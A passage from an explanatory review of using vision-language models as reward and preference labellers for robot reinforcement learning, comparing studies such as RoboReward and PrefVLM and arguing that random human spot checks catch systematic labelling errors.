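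Scarcity can't explain everything, because RL-VLM-F also did worse than ERL-VLM on Sweep Into and Soccer, with 10,000 queries each. Luu and colleagues tried a training formula less sensitive to wrong labels, but it improved RL-VLM-F only slightly. They conclude that ambiguous pairs may have been a bigger problem than wrong labels. But systematic labeling errors could also be the cause, since a formula that tolerates random errors wouldn't correct them.

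The paper reports that Gemini's ratings of single images from expert runs matched the task's success or failure 90% of the time on Sweep Into, 65% on Drawer Open and 67% on Soccer. It doesn't report how often Gemini's comparisons were right, and the single-image figures can't be converted into agreement rates for pairs.

### Scores and longer rankings

*RoboReward* directly relates a model's accuracy to the quality of the policies trained on its judgments. It trained a VLM to score the progress of simulated robots in videos from 1 to 5, and saved several versions during training. Later versions scored new videos more accurately. It then used each version, and the original model before this training, to provide the reward for the same learning algorithm on three tasks.

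More accurate versions of the model led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This is good evidence that accuracy matters, because the errors came from a real model rather than random flips. But the coefficient covers all three tasks together, so part of the correlation could arise if some tasks were harder both to score and to learn. The robots also started with policies trained on demonstrations, which is easier than starting from nothing. The models' scores for single videos were compared with the simulator's progress measure, so the result doesn't give a rate of agreement on pairs or the minimum agreement a labeller would need.

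The form of the reward also mattered. A model trained to predict only success or failure produced clearly worse policies than one trained to predict progress.

On real robots, policies trained on scores from the finished RoboReward model succeeded more often than those trained on scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, but less often than those trained with rewards from people. Because it includes human rewards, this comparison is more relevant than PrefVLM's to the need for human correction, but it concerns rewards for whole attempts rather than choices between two attempts.

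Newer models can also rank several images in one reply. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images by progress. They trained reward models on the rankings with the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best image, then of the best one left, and so on. They tested the method on three Meta-World tasks. The paper reports that the best version reached a mean final success rate of 86% and matched policies trained with the oracle on Drawer Open.

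The abstract and the list of contributions mention only how well the policies did, not how often Luna's rankings matched the simulator's. An agreement rate would also need careful interpretation, because errors within a ranking aren't independent. A ranking of five images implies ten comparisons. If Luna put the best image last and ordered the others correctly, that one mistake would make four of the ten wrong. The estimate that 25 times as many labels are needed at 60% accuracy would not apply to errors grouped this way.

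### Whether people still need to correct the labels

The best argument for using VLM labels alone is that policies trained on them have often succeeded. RL-VLM-F's policies matched those trained on oracle labels in six of seven tasks, and PLARE's came close on two of four. Agreement of about 70% was enough for Drawer Open. Random errors also matter less when labels can be collected quickly. Gemini took about ten hours to compare 10,000 pairs for PLARE, which would take one person about 33 hours. Collecting six times as many labels to make up for 70% accuracy would take Gemini about two and a half days.

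This argument depends on the errors being mostly random, and none of these studies shows that they are. On Sweep Into and Door Open, PLARE's policies achieved only about half of the possible improvement, even with 10,000 labels per task. Most of the successes are also on short simulated tasks with a clear goal. The real-robot results in *RoboReward* suggest that human judgment still leads to better policies in less controlled conditions, although a newer VLM might do as well.

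PrefVLM's failure without human labels may not apply to VLMs that can compare clips in words, because the model it used, LIV, is much more limited. Its results do support a mixed approach, in which a few accurate human labels make many model-generated labels more useful.

PrefVLM mostly requests human labels for pairs where the vision-language model's label and the reward model's prediction partly disagree. This saves human effort if the vision-language model's errors are random. But if it always labelled hovering as better than grasping, the reward model trained on its labels would soon do the same. The two would then agree on those pairs, so the program would treat the labels as reliable and never show them to a person.

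Checking a random sample avoids this problem. In the hovering example, 100 random pairs would include about ten that compare hovering with grasping, and a person would see that the labeller got all of them wrong in the same direction. Checking the 100 pairs would take 20 minutes at 12 seconds each. If the policy has already stopped grasping, someone would first have to add recordings of successful grasps to the sample.
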